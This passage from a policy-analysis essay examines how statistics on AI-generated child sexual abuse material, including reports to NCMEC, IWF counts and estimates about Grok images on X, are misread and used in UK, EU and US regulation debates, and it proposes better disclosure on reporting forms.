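Banning wholly synthetic images requires a different argument, because they show no identifiable child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest, with appropriate caution, that such material may make abuse seem normal and draw in people who would otherwise not have offended. They also reject the idea that it could reduce harm by replacing images of real abuse. Even a perfect count of images could not settle these claims, which are about how people behave after seeing the material and need studies of offenders.

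Budgets, on the other hand, depend directly on volume. Suppose NCMEC needed ten minutes for each AI-related report, and each employee worked 1,600 hours a year:

| Number of reports | Hours | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 250,000 | 156 |
| 400,000 | 67,000 | 42 |
| 7,000 | 1,200 | Fewer than one |

The ten-minute figure is invented, and a report with no file attached probably takes less time. But the example shows why Pfefferkorn worries that a wrong total could distort estimates of NCMEC's needs. The number of AI-generated images is also the wrong basis for a staffing plan, because staff have to deal with reports that turn out to be false too.

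Anyone assessing a law that requires companies to scan users' messages also needs an estimate of prevalence. Suppose a company scans a billion images with a classifier that finds 80% of new abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If one image in 10,000 is abusive, the company finds 80,000 abusive images and raises about a million false alarms. If one in a million is abusive, it finds 800 and still raises about a million false alarms. Someone could reasonably support the law in the first case and oppose it in the second. With an agreed estimate, people who value privacy and child protection differently would still disagree, but they would be judging the same trade-off.

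### Figures behind recent decisions in the UK, EU and US

In March 2026 the IWF called on the UK government to require companies to test and safeguard AI models before release. The government had already moved to allow approved bodies such as the IWF to test models. The IWF's announcement cited the 14% rise in AI files, the 260-fold rise in videos, and a Savanta poll in which 82% of 2,204 adults supported regulation to make AI systems safe by design.

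These figures show that the material exists and that the IWF found more of it. They do not show that compulsory testing would reduce it, because they do not identify which models produced the 8,029 files. If most came from models that people had already downloaded, testing new ones would have little immediate effect. A better argument for testing would use evidence about the models themselves, for example that some recent releases can produce such images and that safer training prevents it. The poll measures public support, which matters politically, but it does not measure prevalence.

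The IWF also reported that 65% of the AI-generated videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos, and concluded that people use AI to create more violent content. The difference is too big to come from rounding or a few unusual files. But analysts may find AI videos in different places from other videos, and only about 23% of AI-generated still images were in the most severe category. The figures therefore support the claim only for the videos the IWF found.

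The UK's planned ban on nudification apps, which the IWF welcomed in December 2025, needed less statistical support than a ban that included ordinary face-swap apps would. If an app's purpose is to undress people without their consent, showing what it does is enough to justify banning it. Many face-swap apps can also produce nude images, but a government that wanted to include them would need to know how much of their use is abusive, and nobody has that figure.

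The IWF used its count of 6,310 images in the first half of 2026 to argue for EU action (*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*). Pandey also links the figure to renewed calls for regulation. The count does show a higher monthly rate than in either of the previous two years. However, member states' laws are better evidence than the count for the specific complaint that AI CSAM remains legal in some of them, because a gap in the law exists regardless of how many images are found.

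Conger and colleagues note that governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigating Grok before the estimates came out on 22 January 2026. Anyone could see the pictures on X, so the governments did not need a sample of 20,000 images to begin. The newspaper's article later appeared among the documents of the US House of Representatives. The estimates could support the claim there that an account posted millions of sexualised images within days. They could not show how many of the images were illegal, and a prosecutor would still have to prove that particular images broke a particular law.

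### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

Governments will want to know whether these measures worked, and the obvious check is to compare reports before and after. The trouble is that a law against abuse often changes how people report it:

Reports = incidents × share reported

Suppose 1,000 people a year are victims of synthetic intimate imagery and 10% report it, which gives 100 reports. A new law deters some offenders, so the number of victims falls to 700. The law also sets up a helpline and attracts publicity, so 20% of victims now report. Official figures then show a 40% increase in reports, from 100 to 140, even though the law has reduced abuse by 30%.

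The figures can also make a useless law look like a success. If the law drives offenders from public websites to encrypted chats, people can report a smaller share of the imagery. New offences cause a more basic problem, because police record no crimes of creating sexual deepfakes until a country makes it illegal, and any they record afterwards appear as an increase. A wider legal definition of CSAM similarly raises hotline counts as soon as it takes effect.

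A repeated survey avoids some of these problems because it can include victims who never report, but it has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in annual victimisation from 2% to 1.5%, researchers would need about 10,800 respondents before the law and another 10,800 after it. UNICEF's surveys had around 1,000 children per country. Many countries also lack a baseline survey. According to Tech Times UK, only 22 of the 103 countries and areas in Childlight's 2026 index had representative survey data on both offline and technology-facilitated abuse.

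Even a real fall might have another cause, such as a popular app closing down. Researchers can partly deal with this by running the same survey in a similar country without the law:

Effect of the law = change in the country with the law − change in the country without it

If victimisation rose from 2% to 2.5% in a country that passed a law and from 2% to 3.5% in a country that did not, the law would seem to have prevented a further rise of one percentage point in the first country. This assumes that victimisation would have risen equally in both countries without the law. Several surveys from before the law could make that assumption more believable if they showed similar trends in the two countries, but they would have to begin years before anyone knew whether the law would pass.

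### What a usable figure must disclose

Most of the errors above could have been avoided if a few facts had travelled with the number.

| What to disclose | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| The unit | Reports became "cases" and then images |
| What the label means | Known CSAM in training data became AI-generated CSAM |
| The denominator | A share of 11,108 assessed images became a share of 20,254 |
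| The exact period | Half a year of reports became a two-year total |
| Changes in method | A rise from 2023 included months when the form had no AI checkbox |
| Revisions | A total of 1.5 million became 400,000 with no explanation on the page |

Publishers should also give the labelling error rate, where they know it, and the largest contributor's share of the total. Giving that share alone would not be enough. The New York Times reported that Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, but most readers still drew the wrong conclusion because nobody had explained what Amazon was reporting.

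Finer categories on the reporting form would help, and Pfefferkorn wants them to show what role AI played. Pfefferkorn also notes that the form has no specific field for a hash match's identifier, which would show that the file was already known. Childlight proposes separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children, and material that mixes real and synthetic elements, according to EconoTimes.

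Childlight's categories would help investigators decide which images might lead to a child, but they would not have prevented the Amazon confusion, because Amazon's files were not AI-generated. Pfefferkorn's proposal would have prevented it, but would not distinguish a nudified image of a classmate from an image of an invented child. A good reporting form would record both distinctions and include "unknown" as an answer, so that moderators do not have to guess. Companies could still leave any field blank, as NCMEC objects, so NCMEC should publish how often they do.
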